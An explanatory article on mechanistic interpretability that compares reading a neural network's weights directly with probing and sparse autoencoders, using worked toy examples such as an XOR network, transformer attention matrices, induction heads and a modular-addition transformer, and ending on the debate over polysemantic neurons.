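# Reading a neural network's weights directly: how it works and how it compares with probing and sparse autoencoders

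## What do a network's weights show, and what do its activations show?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, most of them called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody picks the individual values, so a network that recognises dogs or writes French comes with no explanation of how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

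A neural network's weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input, such as an image or sentence, so they change when the input does. Reading weights directly means treating the network as a graph, with its units as nodes and its weights as edges, and working out from the edges what the network computes. Probing classifiers and sparse autoencoders, two common alternatives, start from the activations.

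In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare reading a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. They also compare the weights to a connectome, the wiring map of a brain. A connectome records which neurons connect to which, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Anyone with an artificial network's files already has all of this information in exact form. Voss and colleagues were surprised that researchers made so little use of it beyond a network's first layer. Four years later, Sharkey and colleagues still described a field that mostly studies activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them.

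### Neurons, weights and biases

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Stanford University's teaching slides, *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.87, so with a ReLU the activation is also 0.87.

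A positive weight pushes the neuron's total up when the input is on, and a negative weight pushes it down. The bias sets how much push the neuron needs before it activates. The Stanford slides illustrate the bias's importance with a simpler unit, the perceptron, which outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights fixed at 1, it computes OR (at least one input is on) if the bias is 0 and AND (both are on) if the bias is −1.

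No single perceptron can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969. A perceptron divides its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two layers can compute XOR if there is a nonlinearity between them. Without it, the two sets of weights multiply together into a single linear function, so the extra layer adds nothing, as shown in lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2017).

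The textbook solution, from *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, between the inputs x1 and x2 and the output y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

This network has few enough weights to read in full. Both hidden neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 1, so each starts from the number of inputs that are on. With no bias, h1 outputs that count. The bias of −1 on h2 keeps it at zero unless both binary inputs are on, so h2 computes AND. The output is the count minus twice the AND, so counts of 0, 1 and 2 give 0, 1 and 0. The weights therefore show that the network computes XOR, without anyone having to run it.

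The weights also show what the network does with inputs other than the four binary ones. As the sum x1 + x2 grows from zero, y rises to 1, falls back to 0 when the sum reaches 2, and then goes negative. For example, the input (3, 0) gives 3 − 4 = −1. So "XOR" correctly describes this network only when its inputs are limited to 0 and 1, and the weights don't show that limit.

### The same network from its activations

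Running the network on every binary input gives this:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table is a complete record of the network's behaviour on these inputs, and its last column is XOR, but it does not determine the mechanism. Replacing h2 with ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3) leaves every entry unchanged, because the new total is also 1 when both inputs are on and negative otherwise. Yet at the input (0.8, 0.8), the original network outputs 0.4 and the altered one outputs 1.2. Different weights can therefore produce the same activations on all the data a researcher has, but different outputs on other inputs.

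Activations show which inputs actually occur, and weights do not. Suppose the two inputs are never on together in some dataset. Then h2 is always zero, and the network behaves exactly like OR on that dataset. The activations alone would not reveal what h2 is for, but someone with only the weights would see a strong connection of −2 and could not tell that it never has any effect on this data.

In a network of realistic size, researchers can read the connections straight from the model file, but they have a more basic need for activations, which is to label the neurons. The inputs of the XOR network come with names, but a weight between neuron 208 in one layer and neuron 342 in another means little until somebody finds out what each neuron responds to. Voss and colleagues call this the problem of contextualising weights, and compare solving it to naming the variables in a decompiled program.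 For image models, they use feature visualisation, which produces a synthetic picture that strongly excites a chosen neuron. For language models, researchers more often collect the passages of text on which the neuron is most active.

### Transformers

Most of these models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through one set of weights and adds its result back through another, and the stream does no processing. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers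 work on each position separately and contain the neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. An MLP layer is built like the XOR network, with incoming weights, a nonlinearity and outgoing weights, but its inputs and outputs are directions in the residual stream and it has thousands of neurons instead of two. Multiplying the weights one layer uses to write to the stream with the weights a later layer uses to read from it gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of a component in the earlier layer on one in the later layer.

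### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and use the one on which a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They warn against getting attached to this definition, but they do commit to the view that features are usually directions in activation space. If so, a feature may lie along a single neuron, as AND does with h2, or be spread across many.

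A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single label fits it. Superposition is the hypothesis that such neurons exist because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU removes. When two features are on at strength 1, reading along each of their directions gives only 0.5. The arrangement is useful if features are seldom active at the same time, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues show that small networks adopt such arrangements when this is true of their training data.

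A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. The XOR network is a single circuit, while a circuit in a language model might be a few dozen neurons and attention heads out of many thousands. Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing a component, or fixing it at zero or at its average, to see what changes. With h2 fixed at zero, the outputs for no, one and two active inputs are 0, 1 and 2. The network now counts its active inputs, which confirms that h2 cancels the count when both inputs are on. With h2 fixed at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both ablations support the same conclusion about h2 but produce different outputs, so a report of an ablation should state which kind it was.

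### A probe and a dictionary

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property of the input from a network's activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, and better than suitable controls, the activations carry information about the property.

A probe can decode the property OR from the activations of the XOR network's two hidden neurons, even though no neuron in the network computes OR. The probe h1 − h2 equals 0 when no input is on, 1 − 0 = 1 when one is on, and 2 − 1 = 1 when both are, so it is correct for every input. The output weights, 1 and −2, combine the hidden neurons in a different proportion from the probe's 1 and −1. When both inputs switch from off to on, the probe's value changes from 0 to 1 while y stays at 0.

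The network has one neuron for the count, h1, and one for AND, h2. OR appears as a separate quantity only when a researcher subtracts h2 from h1. The output y can be rewritten as (h1 − h2) − h2, which is OR minus AND, but this doesn't show that the network uses OR, because y can be rewritten as p + (y − p) for any quantity p that a probe reads. The probe's perfect score is evidence that an observer can extract OR from the hidden layer. It doesn't show whether the network uses OR, which in this case is better checked by looking at the weights.

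A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature.

For the XOR network, one can write a suitable dictionary by hand. The hidden layer only takes the values (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), so the dictionary can have the entries (1,0) and (2,1). The state "one input on" then uses only the first entry, "both on" uses only the second, and "neither on" uses none. This description is simpler than the one the neurons give, since "both on" activates h1 and h2 together, and a researcher could reach it without looking at the weights.

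The dictionary alone doesn't show how either state affects the output. Finding that requires multiplying each entry by the output weights, 1 and −2. The direction (1,0) has an effect of 1·1 − 2·0 = 1, and the direction (2,1) has an effect of 1·2 − 2·1 = 0. The state with one input on therefore raises the output, while the state with both on leaves it at zero because two contributions cancel. Sharkey and colleagues raise this as a general limitation. Dictionaries of this kind decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, and describing the mechanisms takes further work.

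The method's results are easier to check in this toy example than in a language model. The dictionary here has two entries for a two-dimensional space, whereas an SAE for a language model may have thousands or millions, many more than the activations have dimensions, and nobody has a list of the true states to compare the entries with.

### Different weights, same function

The Stanford slides note that their weights for AND and OR are one choice out of infinitely many. This matters in practice for reading weights, because some changes to the weights don't affect anything the network does.

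The simplest such change is scaling. Multiplying a ReLU's total by a positive number multiplies its result by the same number. So changing h1 to ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2) makes it ten times larger on every input, and cutting its output weight from 1 to 0.1 keeps the network's output the same. (If a neuron has a bias, the bias must be multiplied too.) But if a researcher ranks hidden neurons by the size of their outgoing weights, h2 looks twice as important as h1 in the original network and twenty times as important in the rescaled one. Rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a path. From x1 through h1 to y, that product is 1 × 1 in the original network and 10 × 0.1 in the rescaled one. The size of a single weight is therefore not evidence of importance unless one also considers at least the other weights on its path.

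Activations have the same problem. In the rescaled network, h1 is 10 where it used to be 1, the probe for OR has to change to 0.1·h1 − h2, and the dictionary entries become (10,0) and (20,1).

Neurons also have no natural order. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their weights and biases, again leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings. In a graph of the network, reordering only relabels the nodes. But there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one training run to correspond to neuron 17 in the next, so comparing two networks weight by weight is close to meaningless unless someone matches up the neurons first.

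The residual stream of a transformer allows much more freedom. Because it is linear, one can rotate it in any way without changing the model's behaviour, provided that all the matrices that read from it and write to it are rotated to match, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore not special. Neurons are, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and a rotation would interfere with it. In the XOR network, the input (0,0) gives the hidden neurons totals of 0 and −1, which the ReLU turns into (0,0). Rotating the totals by 90 degrees first gives (1,0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (0,−1), and the network outputs 2 instead of 0. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a set of directions that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such directions. This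 is a reason to use neurons as the nodes of a graph, but it does not guarantee that each one has a clean meaning. Rotating the stream also leaves the virtual weights between neurons unchanged, since the rotation on the writing side and its inverse on the reading side cancel when the matrices multiply.

### What "neuron graph" means

From here on, a neuron graph is a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are the direct or virtual weights between them. The XOR network's graph has five nodes (two inputs, two hidden neurons and an output) and six edges, five of them...

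with a weight of 1 and the sixth, from h2 to y, with a weight of −2. The biases belong to the nodes. The graph is the same whatever the input.

Researchers also use the phrase for something quite different. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) build a separate graph for each neuron of a language model, with tokens as nodes. They start from the 20 passages of training text on which the neuron is most active. Their program trims each passage to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half of the original activation, replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding to find which ones matter, and tries likely substitutes proposed by a small language model. It then merges the surviving token sequences into a tree. One such graph links the tokens "everyone" and "except". The procedure took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor for a six-layer model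 with 18,432 neurons (3,072 per layer).

Researchers can test these token graphs by using each one to predict where its neuron will activate in other text and comparing the prediction with the real activations. But the graphs summarise activations, so they depend on the text used to build them. Foote and colleagues cite earlier work on neurons that show one consistent pattern in one dataset and a different one in another. For h2 in the XOR network, the method would produce a single path, "x1 on, x2 on", which would not include the weight of −2 from h2 to the output.

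Researchers compute an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, often using learned features as nodes instead of neurons. Each edge shows how much one node contributed to another on that prompt. For the XOR network with both inputs on, the edge from h1 to y has a value of 2 × 1 = 2, and the edge from h2 to y has a value of 1 × (−2) = −2. With only one input on, the first edge has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 0, so the second edge drops out of the graph even though its weight is still −2.

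## How is a circuit read from the weights?

Reading weights on a larger scale began with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In 2020 and 2021, a group centred on OpenAI published circuits from its hidden layers. *Visualizing Weights*, one of the group's articles, describes two obstacles besides labelling neurons: many meaningful connections run through intermediate layers, and there are far too many weights to look at one by one.

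InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in an image. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight in the top row of a 5 × 5 grid means the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one is active just above it.

### Curves, cars and dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are the network's best-studied neurons. Each one responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Much of their input comes from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The grid of weights between an early and a late detector of the same orientation has large positive weights along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The late detector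 thus adds up evidence for short curves tangent to the longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the late detector's preferred orientation.

The labels in this account came from activations. Olah and colleagues synthesised images that excite each neuron, collected the photographs that excite it most, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see whether the next detector in the family responded instead. They then used the weights to support the labels in three more ways: by examining what feeds the neurons, what later neurons use them for (detecting circles and spirals, for example), and whether someone can rebuild them by hand.

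In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors in a small artificial network, setting every weight by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from the original. When both networks were shown synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did. This is a demanding test because the copy contains only what the researchers put into it. The result shows that the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but it doesn't show what the remaining weights do on photographs. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Curves are also a favourable case because artificial ones are easy to generate, which *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the series, gives as a reason for studying them.

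A car detector in a later layer has positive weights from a wheel detector at the bottom of the grid and from a window detector at the top. (A reader's notes on *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* also list the car's body among the parts.) The labels "wheel" and "window" come from activations, and the layout comes from the weights. *Visualizing Weights* also describes a way to label all the inputs at one position together, by synthesising an image that excites the weighted combination of input neurons there. For the car neuron, this produces window-like images above wheel-like ones. The image is muddled if one position responds to several unrelated things.

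Labelling gets harder in the next layer, where InceptionV1 has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Weights can also reveal a strategy that is hard to see in a neuron's responses. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found that over three layers the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a final layer combines them. Neurons that instead detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout might respond in much the same way to ordinary photographs.

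### Expanded weights

Many of these connections don't appear in any single matrix. InceptionV1 often squeezes a layer's output into a few channels before applying a 5 × 5 grid, and the squeezed channels are hard to label. Researchers therefore multiply the matrices on either side and read the product, which *Visualizing Weights* calls expanded weights. The curve grids above are expanded weights that leave out one ReLU. In practice, researchers compute expanded weights as gradients through the network, after replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

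Expanding the weights can make a neuron simpler to describe. One neuron in InceptionV1 combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding its weights one layer further back shows that together these detectors respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

The method fails when the ignored nonlinearity matters. InceptionV1 has neurons called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Boundary detectors combine detectors for both directions. A simplified version has two inputs, l and r, for fine texture on the left and on the right:

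d1 = ReLU(l − r)

d2 = ReLU(r − l)

b = d1 + d2

The expanded weight from l to b is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, even though l affects b. If r is 0, switching l from 0 to 1 raises b from 0 to 1, and if r is 1, the same switch lowers b from 1 to 0. These opposite effects cancel in the expanded weight. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors and suggests looking at the gradient on particular examples, which requires activations as well as weights.

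### Fewer, larger groups of weights

Because there are so many weights, researchers usually look at the largest ones first. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, another article in the series, shows each neuron's weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the layer before and in the layer after. This leaves a long tail of small weights unexamined, and *Visualizing Weights* says nobody knows how much they matter.

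The alternative is factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as a combination of a few patterns. The researchers mostly used non-negative matrix factorisation, which only adds patterns and never subtracts them. When they applied it to the inputs of six high-low frequency detectors, they got two patterns, one of neurons that respond to fine texture and one of neurons that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors differ mainly in where they place these two patterns.

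A pattern can mix unrelated things, just as a neuron can. For example, the basic method puts both directions of high-low frequency detector into one pattern for a boundary detector. The patterns also don't line up with the ReLUs, which act on individual neurons, and each neuron gets its own set of patterns, so it is hard to combine the separate accounts into one picture of the network.

### Virtual weights in a transformer

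Skipping over layers is easier in a transformer, because the residual stream is linear. Suppose a neuron has activation a and outgoing weights o, a vector with one number for each dimension of the stream. It adds a·o to the stream. A later neuron with incoming weights i takes the product of i with the whole stream:

i · (everything else + a·o) = i · (everything else) + a·(i · o)

The number i · o is the virtual weight between the two neurons. If o is (1, 2, 0) and i is (3, −1, 5), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. Multiplying the two layers' full matrices gives the virtual weights for every pair of neurons between the two layers, however many layers separate them.

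The virtual weight covers only the direct route. The earlier neuron may also affect the later one through the layers in between, which contain nonlinearities. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each layer reads the stream, adds another complication. Most of it is a fixed linear operation that researchers can merge into the weights, but it also divides the stream by a number that depends on the input. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues treat this as a varying scale factor on each path and note that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. They also note that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have already written to the stream for every dimension it has. These neurons' directions must overlap, which can produce spurious connections that a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability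 articles, calls interference weights.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Attention heads have four weight matrices each, and Elhage and colleagues show that only two products of them matter. At every position, a head multiplies the stream vector x by W_Q to get a query, by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. To decide how much position i attends to an earlier position j, it takes the product of i's query and j's key:

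score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into proportions A_ij that add up to 1. The head then averages the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by its output matrix, W_O:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where an attention head attends. The output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it moves from there. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, so nobody has to label their individual entries. For instance, applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys changes W_Q and W_K but leaves W_QK unchanged.

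Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. One runs the model on a text, records every attention proportion A_ij, and then runs the model again with those proportions fixed. If the model has no MLP layers and layer normalisation is ignored, its output in the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and every remaining effect is a product of weight matrices.

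### Tables over tokens

These matrices still refer to directions in the stream, which have no labels. In a small enough model, researchers can describe the computation without the stream. The embedding matrix W_E gives each token its starting vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U produces the final scores, called logits. A "zero-layer" transformer has nothing in between, so it computes W_U W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table predicts best when it stores how often each token follows each other token. The same product appears in every larger transformer as the path that bypasses all layers, where it often holds pairs that general grammar doesn't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

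A one-layer model with attention but no MLP adds one term for each head. If t_i is the token at position i, then:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_heads Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j

Each head has two tables over tokens. One lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the other lists how attending to an earlier token changes the logit of each possible next token. Together they give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more or less likely.

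Suppose that in one head, "in" and "at" each attend to an earlier "keep" with a proportion of 0.5, and that the second table gives "keep" an effect of +2 on both "mind" and "bay" (the numbers are invented). After "keep … in", the head raises the logit of "mind" by 0.5 × 2 = 1, which helps to predict "keep it in mind". After "keep … at", it raises the logit of "bay" by 1, which helps to predict "keep them at bay". But it also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", because the second table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found this error in their model, along with many like it. They describe such cases as bugs that look baffling from outside but make sense after seeing the tables.

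Most of the heads copied tokens. In 10 of 12, attending to a token mainly made that token and similar ones more likely to come next. Some heads handled a quirk of tokenisation. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, so when the current token is "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". Other patterns require outside knowledge to interpret. For example, "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, because "nes" is the next piece of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

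The count of 10 heads comes from a summary statistic because each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, too many to inspect in full. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of each output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits, as copying requires. The statistic agreed with the entries they inspected, but they warn that it doesn't prove a head copies, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

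Labelling these tables required no activations, because both ends of every path are tokens. But you can't tell from the weights alone how much an entry matters. A head's entry can be near zero because another head already has the same effect, and raw attention scores aren't comparable between different current tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of a huge linear regression, where every coefficient has a clear meaning but there are too many to keep in mind.

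### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads can use the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer model used this mainly to form induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head at the second "A" attends to "B" and predicts it.

The mechanism follows from the matrices. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so at each position j it writes W_OV¹ x_(j−1) to the stream. The second-layer head computes its key at j from a vector that now includes this term. Its score for attending from i to j therefore includes

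x_iᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ x_(j−1)

where the raised numbers are layers. Between embeddings, this is another table over tokens, and it compares the current token with the token before position j. If matching tokens score highly, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time. Its output-value matrix then has to copy what it finds.

The researchers first worked out what the heads do from their attention patterns on text, which are activations, and then tested the proposed mechanism against the weights. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both the matching table and the copying table were overwhelmingly positive. The test could have failed, because the researchers had noticed these heads from a large product of weight matrices, and a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. The heads also behaved as predicted on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word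 statistics don't help.

Elhage and colleagues made an error in working out which heads feed which. They meant to compare the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves, but a bug made their software compute a different product, which happened to pick out induction heads. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it shows more connections than they had reported. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

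### Projecting neurons onto the vocabulary

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their nonlinearity prevents us from multiplying weights straight through them, but we can still multiply together the weights leading into a neuron or those leading out of it. In a one-layer model, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by W_E shows which tokens at the current position excite it. Multiplying them by W_OV W_E shows the same for tokens that a given head attends to.

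Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by W_U gives its effect on the logit of every token. This is called projecting onto the vocabulary. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the neuron's outgoing weights are (2, −1), and the rows of W_U for "cat", "dog" and "the" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The projection is then 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "the". When the neuron has an activation of 3, it adds 6, 3 and −3 to the three logits. The tokens with the highest projections serve as a label for the neuron, and finding them requires no input text. The better-known logit lens multiplies W_U by the stream on a particular input, so it reads activations.

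Apart from the scaling by layer normalisation, the projection describes a neuron's full effect only in the last MLP layer, because later layers can also process what an earlier neuron writes. Suppose the stream had a third dimension in which every row of W_U is zero. A neuron writing only to that dimension would project to zero for every token, but a later neuron could read the dimension and change the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that in real models, embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most dimensions free for layers to pass information to each other.

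A projection can also suggest the wrong purpose. In some neurons, the outgoing weights point almost exactly opposite to the incoming ones, so the neuron may be erasing information from the residual stream to make room. Its projection would look like a list of tokens it is meant to suppress. Projections also don't show when a neuron activates. Elhage and colleagues had little success working this out for most MLP neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

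### A whole algorithm: modular addition

The projection works very well in a small transformer whose complete algorithm Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 make 7. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and no layer normalisation. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, then rather suddenly began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data. This is called grokking.

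The network treats addition as rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. A full turn corresponds to a multiple of 113, so adding angles drops those multiples automatically. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

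sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates right answers from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their cosines. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

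Nanda and colleagues read both ends of this algorithm from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any notable strength, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five of them. They then projected the neurons onto the vocabulary, here the numbers 0 to 112, which gave a table of 113 × 512 entries. Waves of the five frequencies reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size. The projection covers almost everything that feeds into this network's output, because no layer follows the neurons and almost nothing reaches the output without passing through them.

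Their account of the middle of the network depends more on activations. The researchers ran the network on its inputs and computed ten combinations of the neurons' activations, using the weightings found in the output weights for the sine and cosine of each frequency. Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in these combinations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. These formulas are fitted to the neurons' activations and don't show how the ReLUs turn sums into the products that the trigonometric identities require.

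Ablations tested whether the network relies on this structure by measuring changes in the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised it considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights read halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. The proposed algorithm is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's performance, and the parts of the network it leaves out mostly add noise.

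Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues follow its development during training. They tracked the network's performance with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The rotation algorithm took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, as training removed the weights that had stored memorised answers.

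This success depended on a tiny network, a great deal of manual work and the idea of trying a Fourier transform. Sharkey and colleagues cite the network's method as one that researchers understood only in retrospect, since a person would just add and carry. The result doesn't necessarily apply to other networks that do the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later researchers found networks that learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock", and networks that run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are possible input numbers, far more than the one-layer transformers use.

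Modular multiplication shows that reading a circuit from the weights can depend on how the numbers are ordered. Earlier researchers found nearly every frequency in the weights of networks that multiply, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their listing the numbers in the usual order. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents, as in 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead, a few frequencies are enough to describe the embedding of a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication, and its neurons fall into clean groups. The network turns multiplication into addition and then solves it by rotation.

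## Do single neurons have single meanings?

In networks that do modular arithmetic, most neurons follow a single frequency, so they are easy to label. Neurons in larger networks are harder to label, and without labels a neuron graph is only a table of numbers. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, every edge into or out of it is ambiguous. For example, a weight of +2 from that neuron could concern either or both.

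Most researchers came to believe that most neurons in large networks are mixed in this way. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He had produced some of that evidence himself, as a co-author of *Zoom In* and the founder of a neuron-labelling project at OpenAI.

### The evidence for mixed neurons

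The best-known mixed neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, named after its layer and number. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In principle, it could be detecting a quality they share, such as sleekness. The introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how to check this by generating many images that strongly excite the neuron and looking for other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the article, researchers ran such tests and found only cats and cars.

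Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Anthropic's researchers scored the model's neurons on a scale up to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

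Also in 2023, OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, using the much more capable GPT-4. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages alongside the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, and OpenAI compared the predictions with the real activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

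A mixed neuron can fail this test. Suppose that in every hundred tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens about cats and five about cars, and 0 on the rest (the numbers are invented). If the explanation mentions only cats, the predictions are wrong only for the five tokens about cars, but they capture just 44% of the variance. A neuron with one meaning can also fail if its explanation is too broad. Suppose it activates equally on five tokens about the Titanic and on nothing else, and the explanation is "boats", which fits those five and ten others. The best predictions from that explanation capture only about 30% of the variance. A low score could therefore mean either that the neuron is mixed or that the explanation is poor.

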